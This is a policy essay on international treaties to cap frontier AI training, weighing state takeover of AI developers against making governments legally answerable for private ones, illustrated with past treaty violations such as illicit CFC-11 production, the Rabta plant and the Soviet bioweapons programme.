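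Whether China is already racing also matters. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that it is, because they do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. But they think China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep describing a race. If the US government took over American AI companies to win a race, it could therefore start one. However, The Cairo Review suggests that Beijing may already assume Washington and its AI companies work as one. If so, Beijing would learn less from a formal takeover.

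### Pausing a project built to win

A project founded to beat a rival would be politically hard to stop. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. If Congress created a project for that purpose and the president later signed a treaty capping its work, opponents could accuse the president of surrendering the race. Forethought argues that a voluntary pause could become harder for the same reason, even if the American lead had grown.

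Hastings-Woodhouse would prepare for a pause from the start. The project would set risk thresholds at which work had to stop, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency halt. Before each new stage, the developers would have to make a documented case that it was safe. These procedures deal with danger inside the project. But a treaty may require the project to stop when its work is going well and its managers suspect the other side of cheating, and that order would be harder to accept. Racing also encourages secrecy, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and secrecy would make it hard for the public to debate whether to stop.

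### A takeover agreed in advance

Supporters of state control can reply that a takeover would look different if the treaty required it. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed to take control of their largest developers in the same month, publish the new projects' mandates and admit inspectors from the first day. Each takeover would then be a step towards compliance that the other side had asked for. This reply is a reconstruction, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports the general idea that a project's terms affect its safety and legitimacy. It favours a US-led project with allied governments over a purely national one, partly because several governments would share the decisions. China would still be outside that project, so it might do little to reassure Beijing.

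A more serious difficulty is that a government might take control of frontier AI before any treaty exists. The Cairo Review names four events that could push Washington towards much tighter control: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. All four could happen without a treaty, and a takeover in response to any of them would look like preparation for a contest. Beijing might have started its own project by the time negotiations began. Even if the governments agreed to the takeovers, each would have a large combined project that it could redirect towards racing if the treaty collapsed.

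### Whether a larger lead would help

Aschenbrenner defended a national project on different grounds, arguing that a healthy lead would let the United States spend time on safety. Forethought accepts the basic logic that combining several companies' computing power could speed up American development, and that being further ahead would make it easier for a country to slow down later.

The benefit of centralizing US development depends on how China responds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the US is six months ahead and that combining its companies' chips saves four months. Its lead grows to ten months. If China then centralizes and also saves four months, the lead is six months again, and both countries reach dangerous capabilities four months sooner. Hadshar and Davidson expect a response like this, and expect China to try harder to steal the trained models. They allow that China may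 lack the chips to keep pace, in which case US centralization could reduce racing. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China will not start a war to prevent the US from winning and that the US government will want to use its lead for safety.

A large lead would also make it easier for the US to obey a cap. But a cap that held both countries where they stood would preserve the American lead, so China might refuse to sign it, or sign and then try to catch up in secret.

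## The case for making governments answerable for private developers

As an alternative to state control, a treaty could keep frontier AI in private hands and make each government answerable for what its companies do. Each government would license developers, track their chips and let foreign inspectors into their data centres. A company that exceeded the treaty's limit would break domestic law, so its executives could go to prison. The other parties could also hold its government responsible, which would give that government a reason to watch the company closely.

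This arrangement could keep many of the claimed advantages of a state-run project. Licensing could keep the number of developers small and make any large unlicensed training run a violation in itself. Prosecutors, employees, competitors and investors could still put pressure on the developers. But the government would not directly command the developers, and a company could delay or sue.

It is less clear that a government would lose the excuse of blaming a company. Under the ordinary rules of international law, a state is usually not responsible for what a private company does. A treaty can change that, as two existing treaties do in different ways.

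### When a training run counts as the state's own act

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as statements of existing law. Under the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001), a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it, including a failure to act, breaches one of its obligations.

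*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Suppose a treaty with this limit is in force, and China learns that a data centre in Texas has completed a run ten times that size. Whether the United States is responsible depends first on who carried out the run.

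A state is responsible for what a government laboratory does, because the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's rank or function. This holds even if the organ exceeded its authority or disobeyed instructions, so Washington could not avoid responsibility by blaming a rogue director.

Under the commission's commentary, by contrast, a state-owned company is separate from the state unless it exercises public powers or the state directs the conduct in question. A government that bought a developer and left it as a company could therefore still argue that the run was not its own act. That argument would be much harder to make if the government had turned the developer into an agency.

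The articles also cover private bodies that the law empowers to exercise public powers. If Congress authorized a company to certify other developers' models, its certification decisions would be acts of the United States, but training its own model would not be, because the company would be acting as a business.

### Orders and effective control

Suppose a contractor carried out the run. If the Pentagon ordered it, the United States is responsible, because the articles attribute conduct to a state when people act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The case is harder if the Pentagon paid for the chips and asked for the best possible model, but the contractor chose the size of the run.

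The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for holding a state responsible for the acts of a private group in 1986, in Nicaragua's suit against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The court held that even this much support did not make the contras' abuses American acts. That would have required proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct, including arming the rebels.

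The court applied the same test in its 2007 ruling on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. The Bosnian Serb army, which Serbia had paid and supplied, had carried out the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica. A UN war crimes tribunal had used a looser test of "overall control" in another case, but the court declined to adopt it for state responsibility. It found that Serbia had not itself committed genocide but, as Palassis (2017) describes, had violated its obligation to prevent it.

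By that standard, the Texas run would not count as the government's own act just because the government supplied the money and chips. China would need evidence that officials ordered that specific run or controlled how the contractor carried it out. A government that wanted to cheat could avoid leaving such evidence by keeping its instructions vague.

### What a state owes when a company acts alone

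The run is not an American act if an independent company carried it out, even if the company held an American licence. It could become one if the government later acknowledged the run and adopted it as its own. After Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the court found that the seizure was not at first attributable to Iran, but became an Iranian act once the country's leaders approved it and decided to keep the hostages. China would have a similar argument if Washington defended the Texas run and put the finished model into military service, though public praise for the company would probably not be enough.

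A state can also be responsible for its own failure to prevent private harm. Lawyers call the standard due diligence: the effort a reasonable government would make in the circumstances. In its 2007 ruling, the court held that once Serbia knew, or should have known, of a serious risk of genocide, it had to use all means reasonably available to prevent it, though it did not have to succeed. A state with more influence over the people involved had to do more.

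The court was interpreting the Genocide Convention and did not claim to set one rule for every treaty. If an AI treaty contained a similar duty, China would have to show that American officials knew or should have known about the run and did too little to stop it. Under the 2001 articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs, so China could not complain about lax supervision until a forbidden run had taken place. Even then, the consequences may be slight. Bosnia received no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, because it could not show that Serbian efforts would have averted it.

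A treaty can fix the first weakness by making licensing and inspection separate duties. A government that failed to inspect would then be in breach even if its companies had done nothing wrong.

### The space treaty and the chemical weapons treaty

States can agree on special rules of responsibility that replace the general ones. They did so for outer space after a dispute that resembles the one over AI. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that only states should be allowed to operate in space, while the United States wanted to leave room for private companies. The compromise became Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It allows companies to operate in space but makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" there, including those of non-governmental bodies. Each state must also authorize and continuously supervise its companies' activities.

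On the usual reading of Article VI, a state therefore cannot escape responsibility by showing that a company acted on its own. Some lawyers read the article more narrowly, as a duty to supervise. American law puts some of the burden on the companies, which need a licence to launch and usually must carry insurance against third-party claims.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids to states, and to pass criminal laws that also cover its citizens abroad. A private person who makes a chemical weapon then commits a crime under national law, but the weapon does not automatically count as the state's. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which carried out these duties in the United States, as a precedent for restricting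 private AI developers. They also cite the changes Congress made to the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

The table applies each approach to the Texas run.

| Who carried out the run | General rules plus a duty to prevent | Clause like the Outer Space Treaty's | Clause like the Chemical Weapons Convention's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | The US is responsible, even if the director disobeyed orders | The US is responsible | The US is responsible |
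| Contractor | Responsible if officials ordered or effectively controlled the run; otherwise as for an independent company | Responsible, whatever the orders were | Responsible if officials ordered or controlled the run; otherwise as for an independent company |
| Independent company | Responsible if the government adopts the run or did too little to prevent it | Responsible on the usual reading | Responsible if the government had not banned and criminalized such runs, or knowingly allowed this one |

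A clause like the one for space would come closest to providing the advantage claimed for a state monopoly, because the government could not blame anyone else. But if a government is automatically responsible for a company's violation, reporting it means admitting its own breach, so officials who discover a forbidden run may prefer to end it quietly. A clause like the one for chemical weapons would make honest reporting safer, since a government that finds and prosecutes a violation has kept its promise. However, other states would still have to work out whether the government really didn't know about the violation.

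A treaty could make the state responsible for every forbidden run on its territory, but make the consequences much milder if the government reported the run promptly, stopped it and prosecuted the company.

Under any of these approaches, a government would have no excuse if its own courts had suspended the limit. Under the 2001 articles, a run that was lawful in Texas could still breach the treaty.

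### Finding out who ran it

In the table, everyone knows who carried out the run. In practice, China might have satellite images of a data centre and records of its electricity use, but neither would show who had rented the machines or given the order. A better attribution rule can reduce how much of this evidence China needs, though it cannot supply it. China would have to show only that the forbidden run was an American activity under a clause like the one for space, whereas the effective control test would require it to find out what dealings officials had with the contractor.

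International courts have sometimes dealt with facts that only one side can see. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Britain sued Albania after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. The court would not presume that Albania knew about the mines just because they were in its waters. But since Albania alone controlled the area, the court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, and concluded that the mines could not have been laid without Albania's knowledge. China could similarly argue that American officials must have noticed a very large training run at a licensed data centre, though the argument would be much weaker if the run were spread over several small sites.

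It can also be unclear where research takes place. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second country to operate chips in a third. Their draft forbids each state to host, fund, supervise or otherwise assist banned research, so each of the three governments has to stop the part on its territory. It also requires governments to keep a register of chip clusters, with serial numbers where available, and to update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors who found a forbidden run could then at least trace the owner of the machines.

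States may be unwilling to wait for a legal finding. The draft would let a party take "protective actions", from cyber operations to military strikes, on credible evidence that "a State or other actor" is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement. A company's data centre could become a target whether or not its government was to blame. Uncertainty about who was responsible would therefore matter less, but a mistake about the facts would be far more dangerous.

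### How recent proposals place private developers

Scher and colleagues want a halt that might last for decades, but they do not ask governments to take over the companies. Large data centres could stay in place under private ownership if inspectors monitored them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. The rule would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

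Under the draft, each state promises not to carry out a training run above the limit and not to permit one by any company or other party in its jurisdiction. Before a run above 10²² operations could begin, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. A government that discovered an unauthorized run would have to report it and stop it. Governments would also have to protect people who disclosed violations and set penalties severe enough to deter banned research.

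The wording leaves some doubt about how far a government would answer for a company that deceived it. American lawyers could say that the United States did not "permit" a training run it knew nothing about. Chinese lawyers could reply that each party also promises to prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders, which sounds like a promise to succeed rather than just to try. A final treaty would have to settle this.

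Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, relies more on controlling the supply of chips. His *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that companies first notify their government of planned frontier training runs. Later, they might also need its approval, after making a documented case that the run was safe. An international agency would check each country's regulation. A country without a certified system could not import advanced chips, and a company that broke the rules could lose the right to accumulate them. Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also keeps developers separate from their overseers. It proposes audits of developers above a compute threshold and a network of national AI safety institutes with the authority to pause those developers' work.

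These three proposals put developers under international oversight. Two others rely mainly on the government of the country where the company is based. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) recommends private companies with shareholders from all over the world, including foreign governments. The host government could block a product or halt development, but would promise not to nationalize the company. The company and the government would each have some power to stop the other, which Bostrom calls a "dual veto".

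Bostrom designed this model to share profits and reduce the danger of a seizure of power, and it has mixed implications for a treaty. Chinese shareholders might gain information about an American developer and a vote in its decisions, but they would also profit if the developer exceeded a cap. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad to discourage nationalization, which could also make it harder for the host government to enforce a limit on the company. Bostrom points out that the model is compatible with an arms control agreement, but the agreement would have to be added separately.

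In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft. He proposes that independent experts test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei, who runs one of the companies that would face these rules, argues that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

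Blocking a release would not enforce a compute cap, because by then the company has finished the forbidden training run and has the model. Amodei allows that more aggressive rules may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material. The essay proposes an international coalition of democracies that coordinate their rules and deny chips to adversaries, with each member keeping "full authority over its own affairs". Members would not answer to one another for a company's violation, as an AI treaty would require, and China would probably not be a member.

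### Governments that cannot or will not police their companies

A government can be answerable for private developers and still lack the expertise to oversee them. IFP, a Washington think tank, judged in August 2026 that policymakers were "poorly equipped" to measure and forecast the automation of AI research and its risks. It recommended a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models. Bostrom argues that ordinary regulation alone would be too slow if AI began to improve very quickly, and suggests placing officials inside the companies.

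Washington has shown that it can keep a company's models off the market. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that government action made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes an administration that regularly blocks releases on criteria it has not specified. But anyone can see whether a model has been released. To catch a forbidden training run inside a company, the government needs chip records and engineers who can interpret them.

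A treaty can supply some of the capacity that a weak regulator lacks. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, foreign inspectors would work at the data centres alongside domestic officials. On-site supervision has precedents in private industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without federal inspectors present.

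A lack of will is harder to remedy. Defence contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across politically important districts, and Bostrom expects AI companies to try similar tactics. Amodei warns that companies have sometimes grown powerful enough to capture the state, as in the American Gilded Age. A government might also want the forbidden model for itself. It could then license the company, inspect it badly and claim to have been deceived.

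Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. If their leaders accepted this, each government would have its own reason to police its companies. Otherwise, the governments would need to be threatened with consequences. The threat Belfield describes, withholding chips, would work on countries that import them. It would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips, and less and less effect on China as its own chip industry grows.

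State control would help only a government that wants to comply but cannot make its companies do so. If the government cannot do so because it lacks technical staff, it would also find it hard to run a frontier laboratory. A president who would let a favoured company exceed the cap would be unlikely to stop a state project from exceeding it. If the developer were private, a later administration could at least prosecute its executives.

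## Whether firms or governments break treaties

State control would help an AI treaty most if the main danger is companies that defy their governments, and least if it is governments that deliberately break their promises. There is no AI treaty to learn from, so this section looks at older agreements on weapons and pollution. Of the five episodes below, companies were behind two, in China and West Germany, and the Soviet government was behind another two. In the fifth, a CIA official kept a poison after President Nixon had ordered it destroyed.

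### Banned CFC-11 in eastern China

Manufacturers once used CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing it by 2010, and governments had reported almost no production since 2006. The amount in the air should have kept falling as old foam leaked the last of its gas, but after 2012 the decline slowed by about half.

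Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) estimated in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that global CFC-11 emissions rose by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, from an average of 54,000 in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016. Changes in the upper atmosphere might explain up to half of the increase. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by half, which suggested a source in the north. After 2012, a station in Hawaii began to detect extra CFC-11 in the same air as other industrial gases from eastern Asia.

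Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again without reporting it. They considered innocent explanations, such as the demolition of old buildings, which releases the gas. But emissions from demolition should have shown up first in rich countries, which had used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, and US emissions were falling.

A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace part of the rise to eastern China. Annual emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was 40 to 60% of the global rise, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, and the rest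 still had no known source.

The stations could locate the emissions, but identifying the factories, or even the industry, required visits. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the New York Times had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas. The banned gas was cheaper than its replacements, which gave foam makers a motive. There is no public evidence that Beijing ordered or approved the production, and it is unclear how much local officials knew.

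Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants, and emissions fell quickly. By 2019 eastern China was emitting about 5,000 tonnes a year, less than the 7,200 tonnes a year it emitted in 2008–2012, and global emissions were back near their earlier level. China faced no sanctions.

China's government has more power over its companies than most governments do, yet some of those companies violated a treaty for about six years. Nationalizing the chemical industry probably would not have prevented this. The reporters found small foam factories buying from illegal suppliers, and taking over the large, registered producers would not have stopped them. A government that took over its frontier AI developers would still have to police everyone else with enough chips to violate a treaty.

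### A German company and a Libyan poison gas plant

In the 1980s Imhausen-Chemie, a West German company, helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until 1993, so there was no worldwide ban on making such weapons. But West Germany had made a binding promise not to produce them or pass them on, and its leaders did not want German companies helping Libya. The case is therefore better evidence about whether a government can control its companies than about treaty compliance.

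The company's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, took the contract in 1984, supposedly for a plant to make medicines and insecticides. He admitted at his trial that he soon realized the plant was for nerve gas, according to TIME. He set up a dummy company in Hong Kong to hide the real customer, and made a $12 million profit.

The West German government received a good tip within a year. The first report to name Imhausen came from the German embassy in Moscow in July 1985, according to a chronology the government later gave to parliament (Bundesregierung, 1989). A source had told the embassy that Imhausen was supplying a pharmaceutical project in Hong Kong, that the customer wanted glass pipes instead of steel ones, and that the true destination might be Libya. The export office found no licence applications from Imhausen in its files. The foreign intelligence service replied that it had no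 information and that glass pipes were no sign of poison gas. The chronology lists no further action on the tip.

By August 1987 German intelligence had a satellite image of Rabta and thought it was very probably a weapons plant, but in January 1988 it still believed that no West German company had taken part. In May the US embassy handed over a note that named Imhausen. The finance ministry ordered an audit of another company in the note but thought the details about Imhausen were too vague to order one there. Customs investigators began discreet inquiries in August, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl first heard about the company in October. The government ordered an audit of Imhausen at the end of December, knowing that press reports were about to appear. Prosecutors opened a criminal case on 13 January 1989, three and a half years after the tip from Moscow.

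Kohl and his foreign minister had at first rejected the accusations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*. German law required no licence to export the technical plans for a chemical plant, and it was not a crime for a German engineer to help build a weapons factory abroad, so prosecutors had to rely on export rules and tax evasion charges. A court nevertheless sentenced Hippenstiel-Imhausen to five years in prison, and in 1991 three of his staff received sentences of 10 to 16 months, one of them suspended.

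The government tightened export controls and made it a crime to help develop chemical weapons, but this did not end the trade. DW's *German Sentenced Over Libyan Weapons Deal* (2008) describes three men who supplied Libya's weapons programme in the 1990s. Two went to prison in 1997, and the third received a suspended sentence 11 years later.

Salzgitter AG, a company owned by the federal government, was also involved. The July 1985 tip mentioned a state-owned group, and in November 1988 German intelligence reported that Salzgitter had supplied plans for the plant. Prosecutors investigated 19 people, mainly at Imhausen and at Salzgitter's construction subsidiary, according to an answer the government gave the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Salzgitter's staff may have believed that the customer was in Hong Kong. In any case, owning the company had not alerted ministers to its work. A government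 that bought an AI developer and left the managers to run it could be just as poorly informed.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Soviet leaders had decided sometime between 1969 and 1971 to greatly expand their biological weapons programme, according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*.

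The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov did most to persuade Soviet leaders to develop new biological weapons. He argued that genetic engineering could produce deadlier germs and that the Americans were likely to try it. His own aim may have been to help Soviet biology, which was far behind the West. He reportedly remarked that the Communist Party would not pay for ten new medicines but would fully support one new weapon. The largest known violation of an arms control treaty may therefore have begun partly because a scientist wanted research funding.

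Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on weapons under civilian cover, and five more sites run by the military. The programme was more secret than the nuclear one because the treaty made it illegal. Zilinskas thinks that only a few people even on the military's General Staff knew about the plans to expand it. Managers at Biopreparat knew about their own work but not about top-level decisions.

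Western governments had grounds for suspicion from 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Much better evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, his account implied a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, defected in 1992 and provided more evidence.

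The programme continued after Pasechnik exposed it. The journalist David Hoffman, who has published internal Soviet papers from this period, describes how quietly the West responded in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). President George H. W. Bush did not raise the matter when he met Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1989. The British and American ambassadors protested in private in May 1990. That August, the talking points of the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, still included a denial that the country had any biological weapons. British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation and ordered an end to the programme in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

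The Soviet Union could probably hide its program more easily than a party to an AI treaty could, because the convention had no inspections and it was a closed country whose scientists could rarely travel. Even so, an enterprise with dozens of sites and thousands of employees stayed largely hidden for 14 years, which suggests that large secret projects do not always leak.

A rival that wants to believe the worst can point to private laboratories that nobody has inspected, which counts in favour of state control. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the US still had a biological weapons programme, and Zilinskas thinks Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the Soviet programme, probably claimed that Washington had only moved its programme into private companies and universities. But Smirnov wanted to keep his own programme going, and if the US had had no private laboratories, he could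 have claimed that the work was being done in a secret military one.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the US and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only at the edge of their territory, facing outwards. The treaty was meant to prevent either side from building a nationwide defence, and a radar deep inside the country could also guide interceptors towards incoming warheads.

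In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It had been under construction for several years, and US analysts thought planning had started at least five years before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Soviet officials maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* explained that this was hard to believe because the radar faced the wrong way to track satellites and would instead cover the last gap in Soviet missile warning.

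Officials in Moscow knew that the Americans were right. George Washington University has published a December 1986 note by Vitaly Katayev, who worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee. He wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland, and that the Americans had not accepted the numerous explanations about space they had received.

A conference to review the treaty stalled over the radar in August 1988, and Washington also held up nuclear arms talks because of it, according to Asia Times. Gorbachev offered to turn the site into an international space research centre. American officials wanted the radar taken down, although one option in the U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* would have let the Soviets replace it with a space facility. In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an open violation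 of the treaty and announced its demolition.

This case is a good test of the argument that a state monopoly leaves a government with no company to blame. Everyone knew that only the Soviet state could have built the radar. Moscow accepted that it had built it but disputed its purpose, so the US still waited more than six years for Moscow to admit the violation. A government caught running a large AI data centre could likewise claim that the computers were forecasting the weather or serving customers.

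### The CIA's shellfish toxin

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and extended the decision in February 1970 to toxins, which are poisons made by living things. The armed forces destroyed their stocks. The CIA had its own small supply, including a shellfish toxin that can kill in tiny doses. Army scientists at Fort Detrick in Maryland had prepared the toxin for the agency to use in suicide pills and poison darts.

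Richard Helms, the CIA's director at the time, later testified that he had told his staff to end the work, but he did not put the order in writing. Nathan Gordon, a chemist who ran a small branch of the agency, moved about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, to a CIA storeroom in Washington. Some of it came from the Army's stock. Gordon testified that he thought Nixon's order applied only to the Defense Department, and that the toxin was too rare and expensive to throw away.

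The toxin stayed in the storeroom for five years. In 1975, while Congress was investigating the CIA over other abuses, the director, William Colby, told employees to report anything questionable, and the agency found the toxin. A Senate committee under Frank Church held public hearings that September, but they did not lead to any prosecutions.

The Biological Weapons Convention had come into force only that March and gave its members nine months to destroy their stocks, so keeping the toxin may not yet have violated the treaty when the CIA found it. But keeping it had violated a presidential order since 1970, and without the search, the US could have breached the treaty without the president knowing. No private company was involved. The chain of command ran from the president to Gordon, but the order did not reach him in a form he thought he had to obey.

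### Governments are not single actors

In *Essence of Decision*, his 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison warned against the convenient shorthand of what Moscow knew or what Washington wanted, because a government's actions often result from bargaining between officials or from an organization following its usual routine. The distinction between deliberate and uncontrolled violations has the same problem, because it depends on what "the government" chose.

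The Soviet biological programme was deliberate, but the people responsible for it were not the ones who dealt with other countries. Under Leonid Brezhnev, the Politburo left most military decisions to the defence ministry. According to Hoffman's documents, the foreign ministry tried to change course in January 1990 by circulating a proposal to tell the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation and to exchange some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected within days, and the foreign ministry gave way. Two Central Committee staff members complained that the deputy foreign minister had had no right to disclose anything about biological weapons, even though the proposal had gone to only 15 people.

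Gorbachev may not have known the full extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme. After the Western protest in May 1990, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent him a very selective account of it. It is unclear how much Gorbachev had known before. If he had promised in good faith to end the programme, the officials running it could have continued and told him it had ended.

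West German ministries also behaved like separate actors, though they did not mean to deceive one another. The foreign ministry suggested an audit after receiving the American note, but the finance ministry decided against it. Intelligence officers had concluded that Rabta was a weapons plant while the export office was looking for licence applications that Imhausen did not intend to make.

The Soviet military kept its country's diplomats from learning about its biological weapons. The security service of a state-run AI project could likewise keep treaty negotiators from learning about the project's largest training runs, and the president who signed the treaty might know only what the project's head chose to report. Taking frontier AI away from companies therefore moves the risk of uncontrolled violations into the government, where fewer people could defy the president but secrecy would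 make their defiance harder to notice.

### What happened after exposure

| Case | Kind of violation | Time hidden | Time from exposure to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Uncontrolled, by companies | About 5 years | About 1 year |
| Rabta | Uncontrolled, by a company | About 3½ years, from the contract to the US note | 8 months, until the criminal case |
| Soviet biological weapons | Deliberate | 14 years after the treaty took effect | More than 2 years |
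| Krasnoyarsk radar | Deliberate | Several years of construction | More than 6 years, until the admission |
| CIA toxin | Uncontrolled, by an official | About 5 years | Months |

The dates are approximate, and "exposure" means something slightly different in each case. Companies and governments did not clearly differ in how long their violations stayed hidden. A satellite detected the radar before it was finished, while the toxin and the CFC-11 each stayed hidden for about five years.

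The last column shows a clearer pattern. The three uncontrolled violations ended, or at least led to a criminal case, within about a year of exposure, while the two deliberate ones took longer. Beijing, Bonn and the CIA's new leadership had little reason to protect the offenders once the facts were public, whereas the Soviet government was protecting its own policy. The toxin case followed the same pattern as the company cases even though a government employee kept the toxin, which suggests that what leaders wanted mattered more than who owned the laboratory.

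State control might have made some difference in the company cases. If the West German government had run Imhausen directly, its officials would have seen the contract in 1984. But a government cannot run every chemical company, and it had no reason to single out Imhausen before the tip. It mostly lacked a law against helping to build such a plant and someone to follow up the embassy's report, and it could have had both without owning any companies.

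In the Soviet cases, the state had complete control, and this did nothing for compliance. The state funded the violations and kept them secret. A private company could not have given 50 institutes a civilian cover story and kept its employees from leaving the country.

### Why five cases cannot give a rate

Two of the five violations were deliberate and three were uncontrolled. These cases are here because they are well documented and differ usefully from one another, so they can't show what share of all treaty violations are deliberate. Another five could easily be all deliberate or all uncontrolled.

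A larger sample would still include only discovered violations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies and governments each commit 100 violations, and that outsiders discover half of the companies' violations but only a tenth of the governments'. The record would then contain 50 company violations and 10 government ones, and companies would look five times as likely to cheat. The bias could also make governments look worse, since intelligence agencies spend far more on watching rival armies than on watching foam factories.

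Thousands of companies could have made or used CFC-11 illegally, but only two governments could have violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. To compare them fairly, we would also need to know how many companies and governments were bound by each rule, for how many years, and how many of them complied. That information is missing, partly because compliance usually goes unreported.

Much of the evidence about the Soviet Union's hidden programme is available only because the country collapsed. Defectors talked, and a Central Committee official kept papers that ended up in an American archive. If a government still in power has hidden a similar programme, comparable papers may not become available for decades.

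The cases still show that a powerful state does not always control its companies, that a state programme can remain hidden for more than a decade, and that a president's order does not always reach the person who has to carry it out.

### How AI compares with these technologies

Every factory that released CFC-11 added to the same atmosphere, so scientists could measure the total without knowing where the factories were. AI has no similar worldwide measurement that rises when someone exceeds a compute cap. A training run uses a great deal of electricity, but so do lawful data centres. The nearest substitute is to track chips from the factory.

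Frontier AI developers are also much easier to find than foam makers, because they are few and need very large data centres. The CFC-11 case is therefore too pessimistic a guide to a treaty that limits only the largest training runs, but it becomes a better guide as the limit falls. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cover clusters of more than 16 advanced chips. A small company could afford a cluster just above that limit and hide it in an ordinary building.

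The Rabta case applies more directly to AI. Imhausen sold plans and expertise, which were harder to control than equipment, and used a company in Hong Kong to disguise the customer. Knowledge of how to train a model is even easier to send abroad than plans for a chemical plant. A developer could also rent computers through a shell company in a third country, and the regulator at home might never receive an application.

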